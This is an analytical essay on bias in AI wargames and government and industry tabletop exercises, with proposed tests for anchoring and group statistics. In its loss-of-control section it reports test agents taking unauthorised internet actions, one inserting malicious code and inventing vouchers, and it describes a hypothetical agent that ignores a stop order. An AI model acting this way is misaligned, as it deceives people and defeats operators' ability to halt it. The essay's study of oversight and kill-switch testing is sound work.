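Four teams normally play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team picks two policy actions, which can be anything from a visa scheme to a naval blockade. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of possible advances in AI. The tree has four levels, and the highest is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

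Each team chooses its moves without seeing the other teams' moves, and can keep some of its own secret. The facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power, and dice settle many contests. But because a policy action can be almost anything, the result often depends on what the facilitator thinks it would lead to. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed slightly in how they ruled on, for example, the nationalisation of a company. Ugaki reportedly reversed a ruling in the Midway rehearsal, but a facilitator with this much freedom can steer a game without doing that.

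The designers made AI progress faster in the game than their own median estimates, partly so that players would conclude that it might outpace their expectations. In 2024, they found that the game's pace had been closer to reality than their estimates. This counts in the game's favour, but the pace was an assumption the designers chose, and its accuracy doesn't show whether governments would fight over the technology.

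### What the rules make likely

Gruetzemacher and colleagues connect most of the recurring events in their games to particular rules, which makes it possible to see how much of the story the designers supplied:

| Rule | What the facilitators saw |
|---|---|
| Companies' advances create problems that governments must spend actions on | Governments react late, and global stability falls |
| Cyber power helps teams steal research and counts towards winning | Theft of AI secrets is among the most common events |
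| After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply | At least one party usually cheats |
| The United States holds an election every two turns, which dice help to decide | American strategy loses focus, and a change of party disrupts agreements |
| Each team that builds radically transformative AI rolls separately for its safety | If any system is unsafe, the game ends badly |

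Under the last rule, each additional system makes a good ending less likely. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one system, 49% with two, and about 34% with three. Several rival systems may well be more dangerous than one in reality, but the players can't discover this by playing, because the rule guarantees that result in the game.

Other outcomes are hard to reach. An American team that tries to nationalise a company must pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks and cannot win the race, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought small firms were making the best AI products at the time. Players can pause before the top level of the tree, and those who did often avoided catastrophe. If they go on to build the most advanced AI, the facilitator typically rolls a die,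 even when everyone has kept to a treaty, so skill cannot guarantee a good ending.

Some patterns had less to do with the rules. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together at one table, though nobody had told them to. No team ever delayed launching its most advanced AI because of safety fears, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the arguments about AI safety well. The format may still have contributed, because teams often reached that level of AI on the final turn. Unlike a real company, which would expect to exist the following year, they had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting.

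### Who has played

The study covers 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the rest: seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three groups classed as "other". The list has no category for governments, though officials may have attended a course or belonged to one of the "other" groups.

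Google DeepMind says that more than 250 people have taken part, including some from governments. So some officials have probably played, but it is unclear which governments they worked for or how senior they were. In March 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, was still hoping to bring it to Washington. He told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI*, that he wanted to help the Trump administration "realize that there has to be some sort of coordination" on developing AI.

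He therefore knew which lesson he wanted the officials to learn. CSER is equally open about its intended lesson, and says the game's first function is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. But CSER also wants to use the game to study how the same people think about AI. These aims conflict because a persuasive game changes the opinions the researchers are trying to observe. Axios went further and wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. A game whose rules encourage competition can illustrate that alarm but is weak evidence that it is justified.

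### What the facilitators remembered

Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox each ran between 15 and 20 of the games, some jointly. They also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. The facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events after each game, but this happened for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

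Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a document based on that person's own forms. The three facilitators then answered the study's questions separately, and Saeri led a session in which they grouped their answers. Answering separately made it harder for one person's memory to dominate, but it could not recover what they had forgotten about the 26 games without forms. The study mostly describes how often things happened with phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games".

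The form may also have shaped what the facilitators remembered. They had to rank eleven themes on it, including espionage, military threats and competition for researchers, and all three are among the study's recurring patterns. Someone who has to look for espionage after every game will probably remember it better than an event the form left out. The facilitators had also been exchanging lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections were not independent.

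The race to build advanced AI was the most remembered part of these games. Companies hurried to be first, and though they stressed safety when talking to governments, they often neglected it in their own research. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Agreements to slow down were rare, and players often broke them.

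The facilitators write that running the games "significantly" increased their concerns about a race, particularly about a direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race, especially if a treaty protected the autonomy of Western states.

### Experience, or the effect of their own rules

Repeated play may have taught the facilitators something true about AI races. They watched players attack even when the leader had taken safety seriously, because the losing side feared permanent domination by a state with opposing values. The rules did not dictate that motive. The facilitators concluded that a treaty would have to guarantee each side's autonomy as well as safety. People who think about an AI race in the abstract may assume that a rival's AI only needs to be safe, and can miss this fear of domination until they see someone act on it.

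The facilitators may, however, have been persuaded by patterns they had produced themselves. They wrote the rules and decided the results of the players' moves, and they concede that they were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". For example, they say the games made them respect the role of chance in humanity's future, but chance decided many of the endings because the rules called for dice.

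Their view of China has a similar weakness. It rests partly on players who portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. But the players came mainly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. The players' choices show how Westerners interested in AI behave when given China's resources, which is little evidence of how the Chinese government would behave.

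How much the facilitators should have learned depends on whether the games would have gone differently if real governments were less inclined to attack. Suppose a facilitator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that governments would attack in a real race, then sees attacks in 30 of 43 games. (These numbers are invented, since the study does not count attacks.) If the rules and players make an attack 70% likely in each game regardless of what real governments would do, the estimate should stay at 20%. If an attack is 70% likely in each game when real governments would attack but only 50% likely when they would not, the estimate should rise to about 89%, although the facilitator would find the games equally convincing in both cases.

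The facilitators attribute their change of mind to the games, but outside events may also have influenced them. ChatGPT was released in the middle of the series, and concern about AI grew among people who had never run a game. People are also often poor judges of why they changed their minds.

Organisers could test the effect of the rules most directly by randomly assigning similar groups to the usual game or to one with slower AI progress, treaties that are easier to verify, or no secret invitation to cheat. If the losing side attacked about as often in every version, those rules could not be the cause. In 2023 the designers introduced a "policy tree", based on research into how to govern advanced AI, and left the games that used it out of the study. Comparing those games with the ones already in the study could also show whether governments still react late when the rules give policy more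 attention, although the groups were not assigned at random.

A second test would use new facilitators, who have been joining the team since 2023. Before their first game and again after their tenth, they could write down how likely they think a military conflict over AI is. Colleagues who follow AI equally closely but run no games would do the same over the same period. CSER already surveys players before and after play, so surveying facilitators would be a small addition. The comparison would show whether running games changes people's minds, but not whether the change is justified. Games by designers who doubt that a race is likely would help answer that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for other teams to build games about AI and compare the lessons.

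### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise follows the forecast AI 2027, in which AI systems become so useful for building better AI that superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. The story then splits into a disastrous ending and a better one. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with a dozen players and a facilitator from the team. Two people played the US president and his chief of staff, one represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

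In that session AI improved at the speed given in the forecast, so the players could explore how people might respond to rapid progress but not whether it would happen. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler's roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. Using dice reflects the forecasters' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI behave as intended, though a lucky roll can produce an AI that shares human values.

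The title of Adler's account describes a change of mind, but he was not a sceptic before the game, since he already agreed with the forecasters that nobody knew how to control such systems. He also notes that his plans were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence, which could make the game too reassuring. Another player was frustrated that the facilitator only had time for quick, improvised rulings on creative strategies. The same player thought a similar 90-minute game had taught about as much as this one, which took more than six hours.

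Organisers have also changed the starting assumptions. One person played two versions that differed mainly in which government was competent and alarmed about AI. When it was the American government, it led an international pause and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily when it was the Chinese government, which the player attributed to China having much less leverage. These results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the organisers' starting assumptions about the governments, though two sessions are weak evidence.

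*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a Montréal group's event listing, describes another version that opens later, in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. In the original forecast, superhuman AI already existed by then. Progress in this version still accelerates from the first turn. Similarly, the organisers of Dark Winter later lowered their rate of spread but kept an overwhelming epidemic. Other groups have also adopted the premise. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how animal advocates in Warsaw ran the exercise once unchanged, then wrote their own scenario to test their strategies against fast AI progress.

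None of these accounts identifies a serving official among the players, although Adler mentions people with national security experience. If the games influence governments, they more likely do so through the forecast, and the forecasters draw on the games when they discuss it. When a reader proposed strategies that the characters in AI 2027 might have tried, a member of the team replied that none of this had happened in their war games, but acknowledged that the players might have lacked imagination. The players may also have had little reason to depart from the story, since they began with the forecast's assumptions and a team member sometimes facilitated.

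## Government exercises on AI security incidents

Former federal officials have played members of fictional cabinets in RAND's games. Governments also run their own exercises, and the sponsors can act directly on the results. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used two exercises to develop guidance for companies, and the US Army used one to look for AI tools to buy.

### Three kinds of incident

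A government that has rehearsed one kind of AI incident may not be ready for another. In a cyberattack, the AI system is the target. Someone might steal a model or corrupt the data that a hospital's diagnostic software relies on. Misuse involves a system that works as it should but is used by someone with harmful aims, such as a criminal looking for weaknesses in a bank's software.

Loss of control can occur without anyone intending harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) uses the term for cases in which human oversight does not adequately restrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats misuse and loss of control as separate possible causes of a disaster that kills dozens of people or does billions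 of dollars in damage.

Attacks on AI systems, criminal misuse of AI, and loss of control can overlap, since an attacker might take over a company's AI agent and use it against others. But they need different first responses. After an attack on an AI system, its owner isolates it and warns others who use the same one. A developer can often stop misuse by closing the criminal's account, unless the criminal has downloaded the model. In a loss of control, someone has to stop the system itself, which may already have copied itself elsewhere.

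CISA's exercises dealt with incidents involving companies' AI systems, and the Army's dealt with an enemy that used AI to attack. The European exercises in which criminals exploited a fictional AI model were also about misuse.

### CISA's exercises of 2024

CISA held its first exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft site in Virginia and called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. They came from government bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, from large companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and from smaller firms that sell security for AI systems.

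The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with companies, led the exercise and was also writing a playbook on AI incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives. Two were about how government and industry could share information and work together. The others were to examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages and to find weaknesses in both sides' response plans. A second exercise later that year tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure that were starting to use AI.

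CISA decided to write the playbook before the first exercise took place, and expected to publish it by the end of the year. Participants could influence its contents, but they had little opportunity to conclude that the country needed something else, such as a legal duty to report incidents. The day after the first exercise, the head of Cranium, an AI security company, predicted that the unfinished playbook would be "a critical resource for all stakeholders". This is weak evidence of what he thought, because the quote comes from the sponsor's press release, where people are usually polite.

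Testing a draft on a second group is normal and sensible. CISA chose that group well, because infrastructure operators would have to use the playbook and most of the companies named at the first exercise were technology suppliers. An electricity company might notice, for example, that the draft required details only its AI supplier could provide.

The process becomes circular when the second group can only improve the answer to the first group's question. Suppose the first group decides that companies share too little information because they don't know whom to contact, so the draft includes a contact list and a form. The second group fills in the form and finds two questions confusing, and the agency rewrites them. This improves the form, but if companies keep quiet because their lawyers fear lawsuits, neither exercise has revealed that, and the sponsor has become more confident in the wrong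 remedy.

To avoid this, the second group would need to face an incident that the drafters did not have in mind, and be free to report that the draft made no difference. CISA could have given the draft to half the teams and compared them with the rest. CISA has published the first exercise's scenario but not the second's, so outsiders can't check how much the incident changed between the two.

### The playbook

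CISA published the result in January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains how companies can voluntarily send the agency information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and how the agency may use that information.

The guide to exchanging information fits the two objectives about sharing information and working together well. It fits the other two less well, because it doesn't describe how well companies responded to the simulated incident or where their plans fell short. Participants may have discussed both at length, but CISA has not published an after-action report, where their comments would normally appear.

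The playbook's scope is not necessarily a sign of bias, since the JCDC exists to help companies and agencies cooperate, and organisations often define a problem as one they have the means to solve. But CISA was already looking for ways to share information when it began the exercises, so the resulting guide is not independent evidence that poor information sharing was the country's main weakness.

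By 2026 a different problem had become urgent. Officials feared that criminals could use advanced AI that finds security flaws to attack banks, hospitals and energy networks, whether or not those organisations used AI themselves. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about flaws that advanced AI had discovered and coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CISA's contacts with AI companies were probably useful for this problem too, and it would be unfair to blame the 2024 designers for not foreseeing how quickly models would improve. But if an agency keeps refining a playbook for attacks on AI systems, it may not notice that its readers have started to worry about a different threat.

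### The Army's exercise of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior executives of technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, designed and moderated it. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the exercise as "designed to accelerate adoption of agentic AI for cyber defense". Agentic AI can take actions as well as give advice.

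The scenario was set in 2027, after a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary's AI launched repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the format as a seminar. Each executive suggested ways to handle the conflict, and officers and officials asked questions. Nobody simulated the fighting move by move, so the suggestions were not tested against an adversary's response.

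Rejecting AI agents was not really an option in the exercise. The Army asked participants to identify existing AI tools that could give its defenders a "decisive advantage", and it had already set aside money to buy some quickly. The premise that attacks would come too fast for people to stop also ruled out hiring more people as the answer. The executives had little reason to advise the Army to buy nothing, since many of their companies sell AI or cyber defences. In Millennium Challenge 2002, Joint Forces Command similarly defined success in a way that allowed it to revise its concept but not reject it.

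The participants had some freedom. The Army also asked them about the weaknesses caused by its old systems and patchwork of networks, and replacing those would help even if the Army never used an agent. The discussion was probably more than a sales pitch, since Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 lessons and none was a product.

Eubank thought the most important lesson was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with the Army accepting more risk during a conflict than in peacetime. The Army began drafting a policy on the question.

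That question was open, but the scenario favoured one side of it because everyone discussed autonomy while imagining a war in which delay was the main danger. If the scenario had instead been set in peacetime, with an agent mistaking routine maintenance for an attack and cutting off a base's communications, the same people would probably have spent more time on who must approve an agent's actions and how to reverse them.

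The Army may still be right to want AI agents. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models with advanced cyber abilities that month, so the threat in the scenario was plausible. The Army was also open about its aim, and it was reasonable to ask industry what it could offer. But the exercise was a consultation, and the executives' agreement that agents would help is not evidence that they would.

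### What the Army did next

The Army planned to have two cyber defence units test some tools, and to try out promising ones within 30 to 90 days. These trials should be far more informative than the seminar if it is possible for a tool to fail them.

Army Cyber Command set up its own programme for developing agents, Task Force Lexington, in the same month as the exercise, so it is hard to tell how much of the command's later work resulted from the exercise. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), by October the command was assigning agents to offensive as well as defensive work, whereas the April exercise had been about defence.

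The command still did not let agents act alone after the exercise. In October, Eubank said that people were checking all of the agents' work. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics officer six months, but this comparison doesn't show whether the agent's work is as good.

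In August the Army invited companies to propose AI agents that could act against intruders on its networks, for a pilot called Project Griffin. The requirements addressed several objections a sceptic might have raised in April. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists a master kill switch, an undo function, an automatic record of what the agents do, and an ability to tell real threats from false alarms. The Army also wanted agents that would not give attackers a new way in.

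Pugh explained Griffin's premise in terms close to the April scenario, asking how the Army could respond if it faced "thousands of autonomous attacks". The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* also quotes him as saying that the Army's existing AI monitor detects malicious activity about 90% of the time. The false alarm rate matters just as much as the detection rate once software acts without waiting for a person, because each false alarm could shut out a legitimate user.

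*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot in October. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* puts the combined value at $2.6 million. Amazon had sent an executive to the April exercise. World Wide Technology is not among the 12 participating companies that Axios names, but two other participants asked to remain anonymous.

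The companies at the exercise had heard the Army describe its problems four months earlier, and the call for proposals was open for only a week, so even a fair contest might have favoured firms that had already thought about the scenario. Amazon's success is not evidence of favouritism, though, since it is one of the world's largest suppliers of computing and the Army considered 108 submissions.

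Pugh said in October that the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". Eubank told the same audience that everyone should embrace it, but he also asked whether people were ready to let an agent take action. He said that, so far, none of the command's agents had strayed. Neither official has said publicly what result would persuade him to stop.

### Rehearsing a loss of control

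The Army's own AI agents could exceed their orders when placed on military networks. The April scenario, as officials described it, left out this risk and instead involved an enemy's AI. Eubank acknowledged in April that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in learning to defend the AI it was using. Defending an agent from attackers, however, is a different task from keeping it within its instructions.

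AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in real events. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing agents' cyber skills, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, recounts that one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

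The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and it found no harm in the outside world. The incident was a controlled test that went wrong, much smaller than the crisis in RAND's Robot Insurgency, but nobody scripted what the agents would do or how quickly people would notice. Designers can therefore use it to check their assumptions in a way that another invented scenario wouldn't allow. One incident with weaker agents does not show that stronger agents would be as easy to contain.

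The same article proposes a test for military systems in which operators would have to show, under stress, that they could withdraw an AI's authority everywhere it had delegated work, confirm this from independent records, and carry on without it. In a hypothetical example, a logistics system's main screen confirms an order to stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

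The Army could run this test on Griffin's kill switch. During a simulated attack, an officer would order every agent to stop, and a separate team would search the network's logs for anything the agents did after the deadline. The result would not depend much on anyone's opinion of AI. If agents kept acting, or if the defenders could not cope without them, the Army would have a specific reason to delay adoption, which the April seminar could not have provided.

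### Rehearsals inside AI companies

AI companies also hold private rehearsals. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water.

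Many of the insiders who spoke to Axios expected a major incident within six to 12 months. OpenAI said that teams in its exercises discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Both accounts can be true, because staff can rehearse an event without expecting it, and OpenAI may have been referring to different meetings from those Axios had heard about.

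According to Axios, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives wanted to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. A company has a legitimate interest in avoiding a badly written law, but its executives may prepare better for preventing an overreaction than for the possibility that strict rules are justified. The planners also assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, and they would learn little about a more moderate response from a rehearsal based on that assumption.

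Preparing for the political aftermath of an incident differs from preparing to stop it. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reports that Guidelight AI Standards, which studies AI companies' safety practices, found that few leading developers had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. Some may be keeping plans private, since publishing them could help an attacker.

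### What remains unpublished

| Exercises | Made public | Not made public |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Objectives, first scenario, final playbook | Second scenario, the draft it tested, after-action reports |
| Army, April 2026 | Aim, outline of the scenario, officials' remarks | Full scenario, the 19 lessons, each executive's advice |
| AI companies | OpenAI's short statement and anonymous accounts | Scenarios, participants, findings |

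The public material is enough to judge parts of the design, such as the Army's choice of question. But as with RAND's games, nobody has published what the participants thought beforehand, so the material does not show whether they were biased.

It is also unclear whether officials used the results selectively. The few of his 19 lessons that Eubank mentioned to reporters concerned the use of agents and how much risk to accept. They gave the public a misleading impression of the exercise if most of the other lessons were about replacing old equipment, but a fair one if those were also about agents.

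Some of this secrecy is justified. A list of the Army's weak points would help an enemy, and companies would speak less freely about their failures if competitors could read the transcript. CISA's draft playbook is less sensitive, because the agency always meant to publish the final version. CISA could release the draft with the later changes marked and explained, leaving out companies' names. Readers could then see whether the second exercise had changed any of the playbook's main ideas or only its wording.

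## What the cases share, and how to test for and reduce bias

The older exercises are better documented than the CISA and Army ones, but comparing them all shows where each could become biased towards a favoured conclusion.

| Exercise | Where a conclusion could become fixed | Who favoured it | Contrary evidence | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway rehearsal, 1942 | The chief umpire's rulings | Yamamoto's staff | Nine bomb hits on the carriers, by one participant's account | The chief umpire cut them to three |
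| SIGMA, 1964 | Officials' use of the results | Advocates of gradual bombing | Escalation failed in both games | It reached cabinet members, but nobody has shown that it reached the President |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | The rate of spread | The organisers | Lower rates in most past outbreaks | Several organisers used a lower rate in 2005 |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Orders to Red during play | Joint Forces Command | Red's attack on the fleet | The controllers restarted the game and later scripted its ending |
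| Alice and Cygnus, 2016 | The choice of disease and the risk assessments | British emergency planners | Gaps in the plans for a coronavirus and for influenza | Officials left much of the work undone |
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–24 | The rules and the facilitators' rulings | The designers | Unclear, as 26 of 43 games had no written form | Unknown |
| CISA, 2024 | The decision to write a playbook | CISA | Not published | Unknown |
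| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | The script for both turns | RAND | Little could appear, as nobody played an opponent | RAND published some unresolved disagreements |
| Army, April 2026 | The question put to executives | The Army | Not published | Unknown |

### Differences and rival explanations

In each of the three military games, people played the enemy, and an unwelcome result emerged during play. A script written in advance leaves much less room for such results. Dark Winter's players could not discover that smallpox usually spreads more slowly than the organisers assumed, so outsiders had to raise that objection. When an exercise produces no upset, the reason may be that its design did not allow one.

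The cases are not a fair sample. People still discuss Midway and Millennium Challenge because something went wrong, and nobody counts the ordinary games after which a sponsor accepted bad news, as the head of FMC eventually did. The table therefore can't show how often sponsors ignore results.

Contrary evidence can also have effects that an official report misses. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded the American side in Millennium Challenge, seems to have taken the loss of his fleet seriously, even though the command scripted a victory. Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, writes in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* that Bell learned valuable tactical lessons about unconventional enemies from the game. Bell later set up more than 20 red teams in the organisations he led.

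The command's own record looks worse. The two veterans of its red teams who criticised the game in War on the Rocks say smaller trials had already revealed serious problems with its concepts. They say independent analysts recommended scrapping the concepts, and the command got rid of the analysts and had its own staff provide more favourable answers. If this is true, the sponsor rejected contrary findings before the main game began, which is better evidence of confirmation bias than anything the controllers did under pressure from the schedule. But the writers are hostile to the command, and the analysts may have had other faults.

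Most of the cases can also be explained without bias, for example by the tight schedule of Millennium Challenge or the British officials' loss of staff to Brexit. These explanations are hard to separate from bias because nobody recorded what the participants believed beforehand. An experiment could record those beliefs before the game starts.

### A test for a two-turn game

Suppose a cyberattack has cut off power in several cities. A foreign state, criminals, or AI agents acting on their own could be responsible. The organisers want to know whether the first report that players hear still influences them after better evidence arrives. They could run the game as follows:

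1. Before any briefing, each player privately writes down a probability for each of the three explanations.
2. The organisers assign whole groups at random to one of two first reports. The reports describe the same damage, but in one a team of analysts puts the probability that AI agents are responsible at 10%, and in the other a different team puts it at 80%.
3. Each group discusses the crisis and recommends a response. The players then privately give their probabilities again.
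4. In the second turn, every group receives the same file. It contains new technical evidence and both of the early estimates, with an account of how each team of analysts reached its figure.
5. Before discussing the file, each player privately rates how likely its contents would be under each explanation. After the discussion, the players give their final probabilities.

Groups that heard different reports should disagree after the first turn because they have different information. By the end, all the groups have the same information, received in a different order. Order makes no difference under Bayes' rule, so the two sets of groups should finish with about the same average.

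The anchoring index measures how far they fall short of this. It is the difference between the average answers of the two sets of groups, divided by the difference between the anchors. If the groups that first heard 10% finish at 22% on average, and those that first heard 80% finish at 43%, the index is:

(43 − 22) / (80 − 10) = 21 / 70 = 0.30

An index of 0 means the first figure made no difference to the average answer, and an index of 1 means the average answers are as far apart as the anchors. The organisers should also calculate the index after the first turn. If the averages were then 18% and 60%, the index was 0.60, and half of the original gap remained after the players saw the shared evidence. An index of 0.60 does not by itself show bias, because the analysts' estimates gave players some reason to differ.

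The index doesn't show which anchor had the larger effect. To measure that, the organisers would need a third set of groups whose first report contained no estimate. If those groups finished at 25%, the low figure would have shifted estimates by 3 points and the high figure by 18.

The ratings in step 5 help separate two faults. Players who first heard 80% may think the technical evidence points towards AI agents when others think it points away from them, which would be confirmation bias. Or they may rate the evidence much as everyone else does but change their minds too little. For example, a player who puts AI agents at 60% after the first turn, and then judges the file three times as likely if someone else was responsible, should drop to about 33%. A player who drops only to 50% has not followed their own assessment of the evidence.

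Experts are willing to take part in games of roughly this kind. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game about a crisis near Taiwan, played by 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The researchers randomly varied what each team heard about the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew, and later whether China wanted to escalate. A team's decisions in the first move did not change the briefing or the options in the second, so all the teams faced comparable situations.

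The two-turn test needs the same restriction. A player whose bad decision has no consequences may keep an idea that they would have abandoned after losing a fleet, so the result would apply best to tabletop exercises with a fixed script.

Asking for probabilities could also change the result. Someone who has written down 60% may feel committed to it, or may think more carefully than usual. A few groups could answer only the final question, to show whether the earlier ones affected the result. The organisers would have to explain the experiment thoroughly afterwards, because half the officials will have started with a figure that was badly wrong. Some may keep believing it, as people did in Anderson's firefighter experiment.

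### Why players in one room are not independent

Suppose 24 groups of 12 people play this game, and each of the two first reports goes to 12 groups. The organisers will have 288 final answers, but these are much less informative than answers from 288 people who had never met. Players in the same room hear the same facilitator and the same arguments, and one persuasive colonel can change the other eleven players' answers.

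Statisticians describe this resemblance with a within-group correlation. A correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in answers comes from differences between groups and the rest from differences between people in the same group. The design effect is the factor by which this reduces the useful size of the sample. For groups of equal size, it is 1 plus the correlation multiplied by one less than the number of players in a group:

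1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3

Dividing 288 by 4.3 gives about 67, so the 288 players carry as much information as about 67 independent people. Adding players to each group barely helps, as the second row below shows:

| Groups | Players in each | Total players | Design effect | Equivalent independent players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 288 | 4.3 | 67 |
| 24 | 24 | 576 | 7.9 | 73 |
| 48 | 6 | 288 | 2.5 | 115 |
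| 4 | 12 | 48 | 4.3 | 11 |

At this correlation, 24 groups can never provide more statistical information than 80 independent people, however large the groups are. Dividing the same 288 people into 48 groups of six provides much more, but it takes twice as many sessions, and a group of six is less like a cabinet committee.

If individual answers typically vary by about 25 points (the standard deviation), the 95% confidence interval around an index of 0.30 runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. An analyst who treated all 288 answers as independent would report an interval of 0.22 to 0.38, which is much too narrow. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times. With only four groups, the interval would stretch from below 0 to above 1, so the organisers could not tell whether players had ignored the first report or accepted it completely.

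In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the human players tended to respond to the weapon's stated accuracy, but 21 teams were too few to establish the effect at the usual level of confidence.

The 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot would give a better estimate. The correlation should be close to zero before play, since the groups are random and have not yet talked. Its growth during the game would be a useful result because it would show how much each discussion brings people's views closer, though not whether they had persuaded one another or merely deferred to someone senior.

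### Procedures that could reduce bias

This test measures bias in the players. Neither the test nor a short training session can correct a lopsided scenario or stop a sponsor from ignoring the report, although training did reduce bias on written questions. So exercises also need procedures that limit what the sponsor and the organisers can do.

**Independent adjudication** is an obvious remedy for a case like the Midway rehearsal, where the chief of staff ruled on his own admiral's plan. Outside umpires are of little use if the sponsor can replace them, as Joint Forces Command reportedly replaced its analysts, so a different office should appoint and pay them. They also need security clearances and time to learn how the forces work. Even independent umpires can be wrong. In the SIGMA games, outsiders would have had to guess at North Vietnam's endurance just as the Pentagon's experts did.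 For the few rulings that most affect the result, two umpires could record their decisions separately, and the report could include both.

**Protecting free play** means agreeing in advance what the organisers may fix. In Millennium Challenge, the sponsor and the game director could have listed the landings that had to go ahead and accepted that their success would not count as evidence. Red could then have done anything else, including keeping its general hidden. However, a free game may end early or move away from the sponsor's question. Free play also makes groups harder to compare, which is partly why RAND's researchers rejected a two-sided game in 1993. A government could use scripted sessions to measure bias and free ones to look for surprises.

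**A log of rule changes** takes little effort to keep. For each change, a member of the control staff would record the time, who ordered it, the reason, and which conclusions the game could no longer support. Van Riper's memorandum recorded much of this for Millennium Challenge, but a routine log kept by someone with no stake in the result would be harder to dismiss. The log would not prevent a bad order, but an officer may hesitate to give one if the report will include the order and name who gave it.

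**Dissenting reports** could preserve doubts like those that disappeared from William Bundy's report to President Johnson. Nagle argues that strictly hierarchical organisations tend to settle on one recommendation before it reaches the person in charge, and lose useful information as a result. He wants the control team to record every disagreement that debate did not resolve. Since senior readers often see only the quick briefing, it should include the main dissent too. Anonymity could protect dissenters who worry about their careers, but it would make it harder for readers to judge their expertise.

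Nagle also wants people to debate in front of the decision maker, because advocates moderate their claims when they expect criticism. This may work with a leader who enjoys argument, but FMC's employees said nothing against the merger their head favoured. Collecting written views before the debate would help prevent such silence.

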